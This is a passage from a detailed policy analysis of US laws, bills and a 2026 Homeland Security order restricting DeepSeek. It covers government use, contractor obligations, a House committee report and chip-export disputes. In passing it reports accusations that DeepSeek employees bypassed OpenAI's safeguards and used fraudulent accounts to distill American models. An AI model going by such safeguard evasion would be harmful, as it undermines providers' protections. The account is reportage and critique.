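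The reported penalties are partly wrong. For imports, the bill borrows the penalties of an existing export-control statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4819, which sets a maximum criminal fine of $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. These criminal penalties apply only to a person who acts "willfully", so someone who downloaded the app without knowing about the ban would be unlikely to be prosecuted, though the bill's civil penalties don't require willfulness. The $100 million fine is for violating the ban on joint research. A company that broke that ban would also lose its federal contracts and licenses, and could not receive federal financial assistance for five years.

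Gupta and Reddie made the most detailed case against the bill in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* (2025). One of the bill's definitions of AI covers any software that uses computation to "collect data or observations, or otherwise interact with humans", which describes most software. Chinese engineers also contribute to open-source tools that American AI companies depend on, including PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks. Gupta and Reddie counted the lines of code that American, Chinese and European organizations had added to such projects and found that these organizations build many of them jointly. They asked how an American company could be sure it was not importing any Chinese work, when companies and agencies already struggle to trace where their code comes from. They also doubted that the small Justice and Commerce Department teams in technology centers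 could enforce such a law.

Their argument about research is weaker in one respect. They report that 19 percent of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10 percent of Chinese papers have an American one, and infer that Americans seek out the collaboration more. But each joint paper counts once in each share, so the gap shows only that China publishes about twice as many AI papers. The 19 percent figure still supports their larger point that the research ban would disrupt a good deal of American work.

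They predicted that the bill would not pass without heavy changes. It has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, according to wtfvote.us' *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*.

### Proposals in 2026

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 would be the obvious place to extend section 1532. The House passed its version on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, but the Senate had failed a week earlier to open debate on its own version, according to MeriTalk. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with a Senate committee draft, so the two chambers had not yet agreed on a text.

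The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026) reported that competition with China is prominent in both versions of the bill. This does not mean that either version would ban more Chinese models. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its bill lists no ban on Chinese AI among the AI provisions, which include security standards for AI agents, a review process for autonomous weapons and a plan for data centers on military bases.

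The *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which Cotton's Senate Intelligence Committee sent to the full Senate on May 20, may go further than section 6604, which covers one application. Its section 711 is titled "Prohibition on certain artificial intelligence models on intelligence community systems". A ban on models would also cover downloaded weights, and "certain" could cover models from developers other than DeepSeek.

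The administration has also considered wider measures. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes officials weighing purchasing restrictions, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, prompted these discussions. In 2025 the Commerce Department had also examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List. The article says that this would effectively block American access to their technology without a license, which seems too strong, because the list mainly restricts what others may export to a listed company. Listing DeepSeek would make it harder for the company to get American chips and software, but would not by itself stop Americans from downloading weights it had already published. Zhou (2026), in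 *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that none of the laboratories had been listed by mid-October.

Congress has turned to competing with Chinese models as well as restricting them. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report which found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, that much of this use is hard to track, and that the United States has no open-weight alternative that matches them on price and performance. The report's recommendations start with building such an alternative and finding out which Chinese models are in use and where. They are grouped under five headings,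 none of which is a general ban.

### Naming a company or naming a country

A ban that names one company is easier to obey and to justify than one based on national origin. A contractor can check whether a tool uses DeepSeek much more easily than it can trace every supplier's owners. Congress can also point to evidence about the company's app, servers and conduct, which the company can dispute. Other Chinese software stays available, including open-source tools that nobody has shown to be harmful. The rules for exclusion and removal orders already require something beyond foreign ownership. The No Adversarial AI Act fits awkwardly with those rules because it would have the same body, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, keep a list based on origin alone.

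A ban that names DeepSeek doesn't stop employees from switching to another Chinese company's service, such as Moonshot's Kimi. If the worry is that China's government can compel a Chinese company to hand over data, it applies to Moonshot's hosted service as much as to DeepSeek's. The successor clauses don't prevent this switch because they cover only High-Flyer's companies. Section 1532 took effect a year after DeepSeek had alarmed officials in Washington, and within months they were worrying about a different company.

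The House Homeland Security Committee's report argues for acting early by drawing a comparison to Huawei. A House committee warned about Huawei's equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because carriers had to replace physical equipment, whereas a company can often switch AI models by changing some software and testing the result. That work still grows the longer an agency builds on one model.

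A country-of-origin ban avoids the problem of substitution, but origin is difficult to define for AI models. The ban would have to specify whether derived products count as Chinese, and whether a Singapore startup with Chinese investors does. The 20 percent ownership test resolves only the startup case. Gupta and Reddie's objection about shared code applies fully to Hawley's import ban but much less to a purchasing rule, because a few Chinese contributors to PyTorch do not make it a product developed by a Chinese company.

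The better approach depends on the harm. For hosted services, country of origin is a reasonable basis for a rule, because the danger comes from the laws the company must obey and where it keeps the data. Origin is much weaker evidence against a self-hosted copy, because an agency can test how it behaves, although the House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences. None of these bills distinguishes hosted services from self-hosted copies. Section 1532 comes closest to a workable compromise. It bans one developer outright and allows the Secretary of Defense to add others after a finding of risk, but does not require the Secretary to do so.

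## The 2026 order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies

Neither of Congress's two statutes on DeepSeek covers ordinary civilian agencies, so until the summer of 2026 departments such as Agriculture and Transportation relied on their own policies. On July 24, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any already on their systems. Reporters learned of the order almost three months later, on October 19, and the Federal Register published it the next day.

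### How the order works

According to Bot Mutiny, Mullin acted on a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council after reviewing it and what the official notice calls "affiliated evidence". The government does not appear to have published either, or named whoever referred DeepSeek to the council. The 2018 act behind these orders gives a company 30 days to argue against a recommendation. If the council gave DeepSeek that time, it had probably made its recommendation by late June, and DeepSeek knew about the case long before the public did.

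The buying ban took effect immediately. It applies to agencies' lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists and the online marketplaces where agencies shop. The removal requirement covers the products of DeepSeek and its affiliates, and third-party products and services built on DeepSeek. Agencies had to remove these "immediately" or ask for an exception. Until the removal was finished, Homeland Security encouraged but did not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on data leaving the agency and flag unusual activity.

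The requirement to remove DeepSeek probably matters more than the ban on buying it. Employees can open DeepSeek's website or download a model for free, so a purchasing ban alone would miss most of the ways DeepSeek could get onto an agency's systems.

Homeland Security could not include national security systems, or systems that hold the most tightly restricted intelligence, in the order because the act leaves them to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither official appears to have issued a public order against DeepSeek. Neither the order nor the two sections of the defense act seems to cover a classified network that a civilian department runs outside its intelligence office. The department's own policy may still cover it, which may be the case at the Energy Department.

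The order also leaves out Congress, the courts and private users, except where a company uses DeepSeek in government work.

The earlier Acronis order also seems to have taken effect about two months before contractors could see it. Its entry on the federal contracting website, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, carries the dates July 11 and September 15, 2025.

### The exception window

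An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had to apply in writing within 60 days of the order being issued. The order gives the effect on a mission-critical function and the national interest as examples of a compelling justification. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, approves or refuses each request in writing.

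Sixty days from July 24 is September 22, so the window closed four weeks before the order became public. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice does not explain how to count the days. Counting from publication would keep the window open until December 19, but "issuance" fits the July date much better, since the buying ban took effect "immediately after issuance". The delay made little difference to agencies, which received the order in July. It was worse for their suppliers, because a vendor with a DeepSeek model inside its product may not have known that its customer needed to apply.

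Unlike Congress's two statutes, the order does not seem to include a research exception, though an agency could argue that its research serves the national interest. This affects the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which can hardly test a downloaded DeepSeek model without running it. It also affects the Energy Department's national laboratories. The research exceptions in the department's own memo cannot override Mullin's order, so the laboratories would now need CISA's approval as well. CISA does not appear to have published any decisions.

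### The stated reasons and their sources

The order lists these risks:

- DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure.
- Creating an account on DeepSeek's hosted service gives the company personal information, and may let it track users and identify their devices.
- Prompts from government employees or vendors may carry sensitive data to China, which "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".
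- The iPhone app "contains multiple critical vulnerabilities".
- The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

The footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, and the House Select Committee's report, among other sources. None of the three is a test of the models for malware. If the analysis is the one NowSecure published in February 2025, it was almost a year and a half old when Mullin issued the order, and DeepSeek could have changed the app since.

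Only the last of the listed risks applies to a self-hosted copy, and Homeland Security describes it as a possibility. The others concern DeepSeek's app or hosted service, so the published case is much stronger for removing the app than for removing a downloaded model. The government may hold classified evidence about the models, but outsiders cannot give it any weight without seeing it.

Homeland Security seems to have met the act's requirement for a reason beyond foreign ownership. The department describes DeepSeek as privately owned and does not base its case on who owns the company. The servers' location and the reach of Chinese law would count against almost any chatbot company that keeps its data in China. The app's flaws are specific to DeepSeek, so they make an order naming one company easier to defend.

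Copying American models is not among the listed risks. The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation on September 8, more than six weeks after Mullin issued the order.

### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

China's foreign ministry objected on October 20, when spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposes "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The same day, the commerce ministry called the measures discriminatory, said they disregarded understandings between the two countries' leaders, and asked the United States to revoke them, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The ministry also said that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever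 they operate, and pointed to China's own cybersecurity and privacy laws.

The ministry is right that Homeland Security has treated a Chinese company differently, but governments have wide freedom to choose the software on their own computers. The ministry's point about privacy law also does not address the main American worry, which is what data the Chinese state can make DeepSeek hand over, more than what the company itself does with data. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests, but announced no retaliation.

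Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the Select Committee, welcomed the order and recalled the committee's finding that DeepSeek is a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. The order cites the committee's report, so it does not independently confirm the report's allegations. Moolenaar also said that the No Adversarial AI Act would go further "by banning all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The bill as introduced would only require agencies to review such models and consider removing them.

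The order was one of several recent steps against Chinese technology. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report, mentions federal bans on importing new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, and a plan to bar Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. Unlike the DeepSeek order, those measures affect what private individuals can buy.

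DeepSeek does not appear to have challenged the order in court. The act allows a company to petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of being notified. If Homeland Security notified DeepSeek in July, that deadline has passed.

No agency seems to have announced what DeepSeek products it found or removed. Within days of the Acronis order, the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, took Acronis products off its online store and announced that it would change existing contracts, according to *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains* (2025). It would probably find less to take down this time, because DeepSeek gives its models away, while Acronis sells software licenses.

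### What contractors must do

A removal order requires agencies to remove products from "executive agency information systems", according to the definition in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Those systems usually don't include a contractor's own laptops. The order applies to the laptops through FAR 52.204-30, the standard contract clause on banned products in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. According to PilieroMazza, the clause's ban on use covers what a contractor does "as part of its performance of the contract".

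The clause works as follows:

1. The contractor checks SAM.gov for new orders at least once every three months.
2. It makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it supplies or uses anything an order bans. This means looking through the information it already has, and does not require an audit.
3. If it finds a banned product, it reports this to the government within three business days.
4. Within ten more business days, it describes what it has done about the problem and how it will prevent a repeat.

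Nobody has settled what counts as "use" under the order. The National Law Review, writing about the Acronis order, warned that until the council that writes the purchasing rules addresses the question, contractors can only speculate about which uses the clause prohibits and whether they must report a use they discover. A contractor's programmer who asks DeepSeek for code that the agency will receive is probably using it to perform a government contract, while a payroll clerk who asks it about a spreadsheet probably is not.

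According to guidance from OPM, the federal personnel office, a wider overhaul of the purchasing rules has also "streamlined" the requirements for these orders and moved them to FAR 40.204-1. Contracts signed under the new rules may therefore have different wording, and contractors should check their own contracts before relying on the steps above.

A contractor normally learns of such an order from SAM.gov or its contracting officer, and the General Services Administration notified some contractors about Acronis. Between July and October 2026, a company with civilian contracts could have kept using DeepSeek in good faith, unaware of the order, unless an agency had told it to stop.

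### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The number of third-party products the order covers depends on this phrase, which the order does not define. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expected that tracking such products would be a major challenge. Before tracking them, agencies will have to decide which products the phrase includes.

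In software, an implementation usually means working code or a running installation, as opposed to the idea behind it. A helpdesk chatbot that passes its questions to a DeepSeek model is an implementation in this sense, and a product built by training DeepSeek's weights further probably is too. The phrase should not cover a model that an American company trained from scratch using the method in the R1 paper, because that company used only the idea.

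It is harder to tell whether the order covers distilled models. A Llama model trained on R1's answers contains none of DeepSeek's parameters and does not connect to DeepSeek's servers. But someone had to run R1 to produce those answers, so the phrase "developed using" fits such a model fairly well.

By the same logic, a programmer who asks DeepSeek to write one function has used a running DeepSeek model to develop a product. Read literally, the order would ban a whole accounting program because of that function, even though the agency could not tell that DeepSeek wrote it and the vendor might not be able to either. Homeland Security is unlikely to have intended this. The finished program sends no prompts to China, and although the function might have a security flaw, reviewers can read and test it like any other code.

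Vendors may still take the broad reading, because the risk of a False Claims Act lawsuit gives their lawyers a reason to forbid DeepSeek everywhere. Homeland Security could remove most of the doubt with one sentence limiting the phrase, for example, to products that contain or connect to a DeepSeek model or a model adapted from its weights.

### Six test cases

The first table shows how the order and the two statutes apply in six situations. The answers for the order are for a civilian agency, those for section 1532 are for the Defense Department, and those for section 6604 are for an intelligence agency's national security system. Agencies' own policies from 2025 may be stricter.

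| Case | Order 2026-01 | Section 1532 | Section 6604 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app on an agency phone | Banned, as a DeepSeek product on an agency system | Banned, because DeepSeek developed it | Banned if the phone is part of a national security system |
| A self-hosted copy on an isolated agency server | Probably banned as a DeepSeek product; no stated allowance for offline systems | Banned, because DeepSeek developed the model | Text silent: weights may be neither an "application" nor a "service" |
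| A DeepSeek model hosted by a US cloud company | Probably banned, as a DeepSeek product or a third-party service built on one | Banned, whoever hosts it | Text silent on services that another company runs |
| A US product adapted from DeepSeek weights | Probably banned, but "developed using" is undefined | Text silent on models with two developers | Probably allowed, unless it counts as a "successor" |
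| A contractor using DeepSeek to write code | Probably banned through the contract clause, but "use" is undefined | Banned in work on a defense contract | Allowed, unless done on a system the contractor runs for an intelligence agency |
| Another Chinese company's model | Allowed, unless built on DeepSeek | Allowed, unless the Secretary of Defense issues wider guidance | Allowed |

The next table does the same for the three main bills as introduced. The column for Senator Hawley's bill covers its ban on importing Chinese AI, which would apply to everyone.

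| Case | No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | No Adversarial AI Act | Hawley bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app on an agency phone | Banned | The agency must consider removing it, once listed | Text silent on whether a download is an import |
| A self-hosted copy on an isolated agency server | Text silent on weights | The agency must consider removing it, once listed | Same doubt about downloads; a copy made before the ban is probably safe |
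| A DeepSeek model hosted by a US cloud company | Probably allowed, because High-Flyer does not own the host | The agency must consider removing it, once listed | Turns on how and when the host got the weights |
| A US product adapted from DeepSeek weights | Probably allowed | Text silent on whether it is still Chinese AI | Turns on how and when the maker got the weights |
| A contractor using DeepSeek to write code | Not covered directly; purchasing rules might extend the ban | Not covered directly | Text silent on whether using a website is an import |
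| Another Chinese company's model | Allowed | The agency must consider removing it, once listed | Same as for DeepSeek |

Every rule that covers the agency clearly bans the app on the phone, except the two bills that work by listing products or stopping imports. The rules are more open to doubt when the model is separate from the company. Banning the model on the isolated server is the clearest example of a rule going further than its reasons support. The only reason to remove it there is that it might contain malware or a hidden weakness, and that risk is smaller because malware would have trouble sending anything out of an isolated machine. An agency with a good use for the model would have a fair case for an exception if it applied in time.

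The American cloud service is a harder case. DeepSeek does not receive the prompts, but the service is connected to the agency's other systems, so a flaw in the model could do more damage there. The regulations define a "source" as a supplier "at any tier", which suggests that DeepSeek still counts as one when another company delivers its model. But a cloud company that downloads free weights may never have dealt with DeepSeek, so calling DeepSeek its supplier is a little odd.

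The order also has the weakness of any ban that names one company, since an employee can comply by switching to another Chinese model, such as Moonshot's Kimi. The council can recommend orders against other companies, but each order would need evidence about the company it names beyond its Chinese ownership.

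## The House Select Committee's investigation and report

Homeland Security's order cited, among other sources, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that the House Select Committee on China published on April 16, 2025. Chairman John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, then the committee's senior Democrat, released it together. It has about eleven pages of text, three of notes and a chart of DeepSeek's ownership. The subtitle calls DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "Latest Tool for Spying, Stealing, and Subverting U.S. Export Control Restrictions". The law firm Mintz remarks in its summary, *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), that the title reveals the committee's point of view.

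The committee's two leaders had chosen much of their policy before they had any findings. On January 29, 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, they wrote to Michael Waltz, the national security adviser, asking him to consider export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, a rule against federal purchases of AI based on Chinese models, and strict licensing for chip shipments to countries such as Singapore (House Select Committee on China, 2025). All three ideas reappear in the committee's report eleven weeks later. This is no reason to reject the findings, since committees usually investigate things that already worry them.

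### Where the evidence came from

The committee gathered its own evidence on two subjects, ownership and distillation. Chinese corporate filings showed that Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek through a partnership that owns 99 percent of the company. Citing published sources, the committee added that DeepSeek had $420 million in initial funding and that it and High-Flyer shared a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. CyberScoop took this as proof that DeepSeek was "far from a scrappy startup".

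The committee met with American AI companies about distillation, and their leaders had "high confidence" that DeepSeek had copied US models. The committee also quoted a written statement from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Nothing in the report suggests that the statement was made under oath, although Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal (2025) calls it testimony.

The rest comes mostly from published work by others. The security company Feroot had found code in DeepSeek's login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI models, supplied the figure on censorship, and the research firm SemiAnalysis an estimate of DeepSeek's chips. The committee mentions side-by-side tests of DeepSeek and American chatbots but does not explain how many questions the testers asked or how they scored the answers. The committee also records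 no attempt to get DeepSeek's response.

The evidence that DeepSeek has ties to the Chinese state is much weaker than the evidence that Liang controls the company. DeepSeek operates in a state-subsidized development corridor in Hangzhou, Liang studied under a professor whose research has military uses, and the company has ties to a state-backed laboratory. None of this shows that officials direct DeepSeek, and many Chinese technology companies probably have similar ties. The Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (July 2025) still described sources as disagreeing about whether the company was state-subsidized. The committee's report gives no example of the party giving DeepSeek an order or obtaining an American user's data from it. The committee's case for calling DeepSeek a tool of the party therefore depends largely on what Chinese law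 allows the state to demand.

### The findings and the press release

The committee qualified most of its findings somewhere in the report. The majority's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), omitted several of those qualifications.

| Subject | The report | The majority's press release |
|---|---|---|
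| User data | DeepSeek sends it to China "by its own admission"; how much goes through China Mobile "remains unconfirmed" | DeepSeek "covertly funnels" it to the Chinese Communist Party |
| Altered answers | "It has been reported" that DeepSeek alters or suppresses 85% of answers on topics the party considers sensitive | DeepSeek manipulates "more than 85%" of its responses |
| Distillation | "Highly likely" | Stated as fact |
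| Chips | DeepSeek "reportedly" uses tens of thousands of chips that are now restricted | DeepSeek was "reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", some of them restricted |
| Ideology | "Xi Jinping Thought" guides the corridor where DeepSeek operates | The company itself is "ideologically aligned" with it |

The press release's worst error is about censorship. The 85 percent figure comes from questions about sensitive subjects such as Taiwan, but the press release applies it to everything DeepSeek writes. "Covertly" is also a poor description of a data transfer that DeepSeek discloses in its privacy policy.

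House Select Committee Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) is a more careful version. It omits the 85 percent claim and a passage accusing Nvidia of "corporate complicity", and says DeepSeek was "likely" trained on material taken from American models. It keeps the word "covertly" and the claim about ideology. Both versions misspell Liang's name.

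The committee also expresses inconsistent levels of certainty in the report. It concedes that the extent of transmission through China Mobile is unconfirmed, but asserts in the next paragraph that DeepSeek "ensures" that Americans' data travels over networks the Chinese government controls. It calls distillation highly likely, then states as fact, without citing a source, that DeepSeek's staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels. It also writes that Singapore charged three people over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline in its notes describes fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips.

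The committee calls the distillation "unlawful", but the only rule it cites is OpenAI's terms of use, and a breach of contract is not necessarily a crime. It also describes DeepSeek's chips as "currently restricted", which does not mean DeepSeek got them illegally. Half of the 60,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate are H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until that month, according to Newsio's *Nvidia says it follows export laws ‘to the letter’* (2025).

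### A competitor's evidence

OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and stood to gain if American customers saw R1 as a copy. The committee published one paragraph of OpenAI's statement and kept the full document on file, so outsiders cannot check how OpenAI connected the accounts involved to DeepSeek.

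The committee could reasonably answer that it had no better source of evidence, because the company that runs a model holds the records of who used it. Publishing the company's detection methods would also help others copy models without being caught. But the committee could have asked a government laboratory to examine those records, or at least said how many companies had reported the same thing.

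Later disclosures partly support the finding. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that DeepSeek had disguised the source of its requests, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of running large distillation campaigns through fraudulent accounts. But both accusers are again competitors, and a later campaign does not show how DeepSeek made R1. When the House Select Committee on China returned to the subject in April 2026, it still called distillation by DeepSeek "highly likely". It also asked Congress to define unauthorized distillation as a controlled transfer of technology. The committee conceded that existing law did not always clearly cover some of the conduct it described, so the word "unlawful" in the 2025 report looks premature.

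Some experts worried that this focus on theft would lead officials to underestimate DeepSeek. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which had warned in March that DeepSeek had made "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own". The committee itself seems to have been ambivalent. In its findings, it calls R1 an "imitation AI model", but in its recommendations it treats DeepSeek as a warning that China can still innovate rapidly.

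Huot-Marchand also quotes Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, who pointed out that American AI companies collect users' data too and do not disclose how they use it. That is a good argument for a general privacy law, but it does not address the committee's concern that China's government can demand the data.

### The recommendations

The committee made two groups of recommendations. The first has ten items, eight of which concern export controls. They include:

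- more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the controls;
- controls on the H20 and on the machines that make advanced chips;
- limits on remote use of American chips in data centers abroad;
- rewards for people who report violations;
- a requirement that some exported chips be able to verify their location.

The ninth item is a proposal for security standards to protect American developers from distillation and theft. The tenth is a proposed ban on federal purchases of any AI model of Chinese origin and on the use of such models on government devices. The January letter would have allowed purchases for "appropriate intelligence and research purposes", but the report mentions no exceptions.

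The second group of recommendations aims to prevent "strategic surprise", in which China develops a decisive AI capability before the United States has prepared for it. The committee wanted agencies to track China's progress toward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), identify the researchers and data centers most important to that progress, and include AI in war games and contingency plans. It also wanted the head of the Pentagon's technology security office to be Senate-confirmed, so that national security would carry more weight in export decisions.

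These proposals do not match the findings very well. The first finding is about the privacy of ordinary Americans who use the app, but no recommendation would protect them, since the purchasing ban covers only the government. Most of the recommendations are based on the chip finding, which is the most heavily qualified of the four. The committee had favored tighter export controls before R1 appeared, and DeepSeek gave it a prominent example.

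### The letter to Nvidia

On the day they released the report, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wrote to Nvidia. They asked for three things:

1. a list of customers in 11 Asian countries, including China, that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020;
2. Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek;
3. its contracts with Chinese organizations under US restrictions.

For each customer, the lawmakers asked Nvidia for the number and type of chips, the dates of sale and the stated final destination, according to Shilov's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*. Nvidia had two weeks to reply.

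The committee mainly suspected that chips were reaching China through Singapore. The report shows Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales rising as China's fell, although shipments to Singapore itself made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia responded publicly that it follows the government's directions "to the letter". It said that its Singapore revenue reflects billing addresses, often those of American customers' subsidiaries, and that the chips are shipped elsewhere, "including the United States and Taiwan, not to China". The committee's figures are consistent with both this explanation and smuggling, because a smuggler could also be billed in Singapore and have the chips delivered elsewhere. Only the customer records could settle the question, and the committee does not appear to have published any.

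Nvidia handed over documents about DeepSeek, which Moolenaar described in a letter to the Commerce Secretary on January 28, 2026 (House Select Committee on China, 2026). According to the letter, Nvidia's engineers gave DeepSeek extensive technical help in 2024 and proposed offering its model to business customers as a ready-made package. Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that nothing public had identified it as a military contractor. He argued that the Chinese military's later use of DeepSeek shows why sellers cannot reliably separate civilian buyers from military ones.

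The quotations in Moolenaar's letter don't show that Nvidia helped DeepSeek a great deal, though the documents they come from may well show it. The letter cites Nvidia records on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and on the 2.788 million chip-hours needed to train DeepSeek-V3, the model underlying R1. Both phrases also appear in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report, which describes the co-design as DeepSeek's own, so Nvidia's staff may have copied them from there.

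*Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the records also concern H800 chips, which Nvidia sold legally in China until the United States restricted them in 2023. The records therefore do not support the suspicion of smuggling that prompted the 2025 request. Nvidia replied that China has plenty of domestic chips for its military and that relying on American ones would make no sense.

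In the letter, Moolenaar also restates the 2025 findings without their qualifications, writing that the report had shown that DeepSeek "steals intellectual property" and runs on restricted chips. He had likewise claimed in a July 2025 letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), that the report had shown that H20 chips "directly enabled" R1's development. The report only lists H20s among the chips DeepSeek was estimated to have.

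### Hearings and later inquiries

On June 25, 2025, the committee held its first hearing on AI since the report. The hearing was titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (House Select Committee on China, 2025, official transcript), but it had less to do with DeepSeek than that title suggested. Members spent much of the time on the dangers of advanced AI itself. Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of AI escaping human control, according to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Anthropic's Jack Clark, one of three witnesses, told members that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. "We have to get safety right", he said (*Testimony of Jack Clark*, 2025).

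On April 16, 2026, exactly a year after *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the committee published a broader report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, and held a hearing on the same subject (House Select Committee on China, *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). The report covers chipmaking machines, cloud computing and smuggling as well as distillation. In it, the committee asks the Commerce Department to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax for the Entity List. The report also adds as new evidence a senior administration official's statement to Reuters in February that DeepSeek was using Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. This supports the committee's suspicion that DeepSeek gets restricted chips, but it concerns a later model than R1.

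At the hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute testified that DeepSeek had carried out "the first highly publicized distillation attack" to create R1. Ro Khanna, who had replaced Krishnamoorthi as the senior Democrat, asked whether distillation was the most significant way for China to acquire advanced AI illicitly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called it "certainly a major issue" but said access to computing power was "up there" too, according to the House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*.

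Later that month, Moolenaar and the chairman of the Homeland Security Committee opened an inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. Lokmat Times reported that they questioned Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes AI coding tools, about products built on such models. The inquiry produced the November 2026 joint report that recommended building an American open-weight alternative.

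The committee's interest in Nvidia has also moved beyond DeepSeek. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel gave transcribed interviews on December 1 and 2, 2026. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: NVIDIA’s Top Lawyer Deepens National Security Concerns* (2026) criticizes both executives' answers on Chinese espionage and the general counsel's answers on compliance with export controls.

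### What became of the recommendations

The committee's proposed purchasing ban has come closest to adoption. Section 1532 of the defense act and the Homeland Security order both bar DeepSeek from parts of the government, but neither imposes the general ban on Chinese models that the committee had requested. In January 2026 Moolenaar also asked the Commerce Department to write rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, which could apply to private companies. The department does not appear to have issued any.

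The administration has partly departed from the committee's position on chips. It began requiring licenses for the H20 on April 15, 2025, the day before the report came out, so the report cannot have caused that decision. By July, Moolenaar was writing to oppose renewed H20 sales. In January 2026, the administration began allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H800s that DeepSeek had used. It moved closer to the committee's position in June 2026, when it blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Trump Administration Right to Close Loophole in America’s Export Controls* (2026).

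A year after the report, the Select Committee was still urging Congress to pass bills on remote access to chips and on security features that would reveal when a chip had been diverted. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a package of export control bills, including one to deter the theft of AI models.

The advice on strategic surprise is harder to assess, because agencies would do much of that work in secret. Its emphasis on artificial general intelligence (AGI) may be misplaced, because Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told the committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal.

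## Whether DeepSeek exposes users' data to the Chinese government

Most of the government bans on DeepSeek cite what might happen to the data that users type into it. Officials rarely spell out the whole argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. DeepSeek's hosted service collects sensitive data.
2. The data goes to servers in China.
3. Chinese law lets the state demand it.
4. The state does demand it, or would if the data were useful.
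5. Government employees should therefore not use the service.

DeepSeek confirms much of what is alleged about its collection and storage of users' data. Nobody has publicly shown that the Chinese state has obtained an American user's data, but banning DeepSeek from government devices can be reasonable without such proof.

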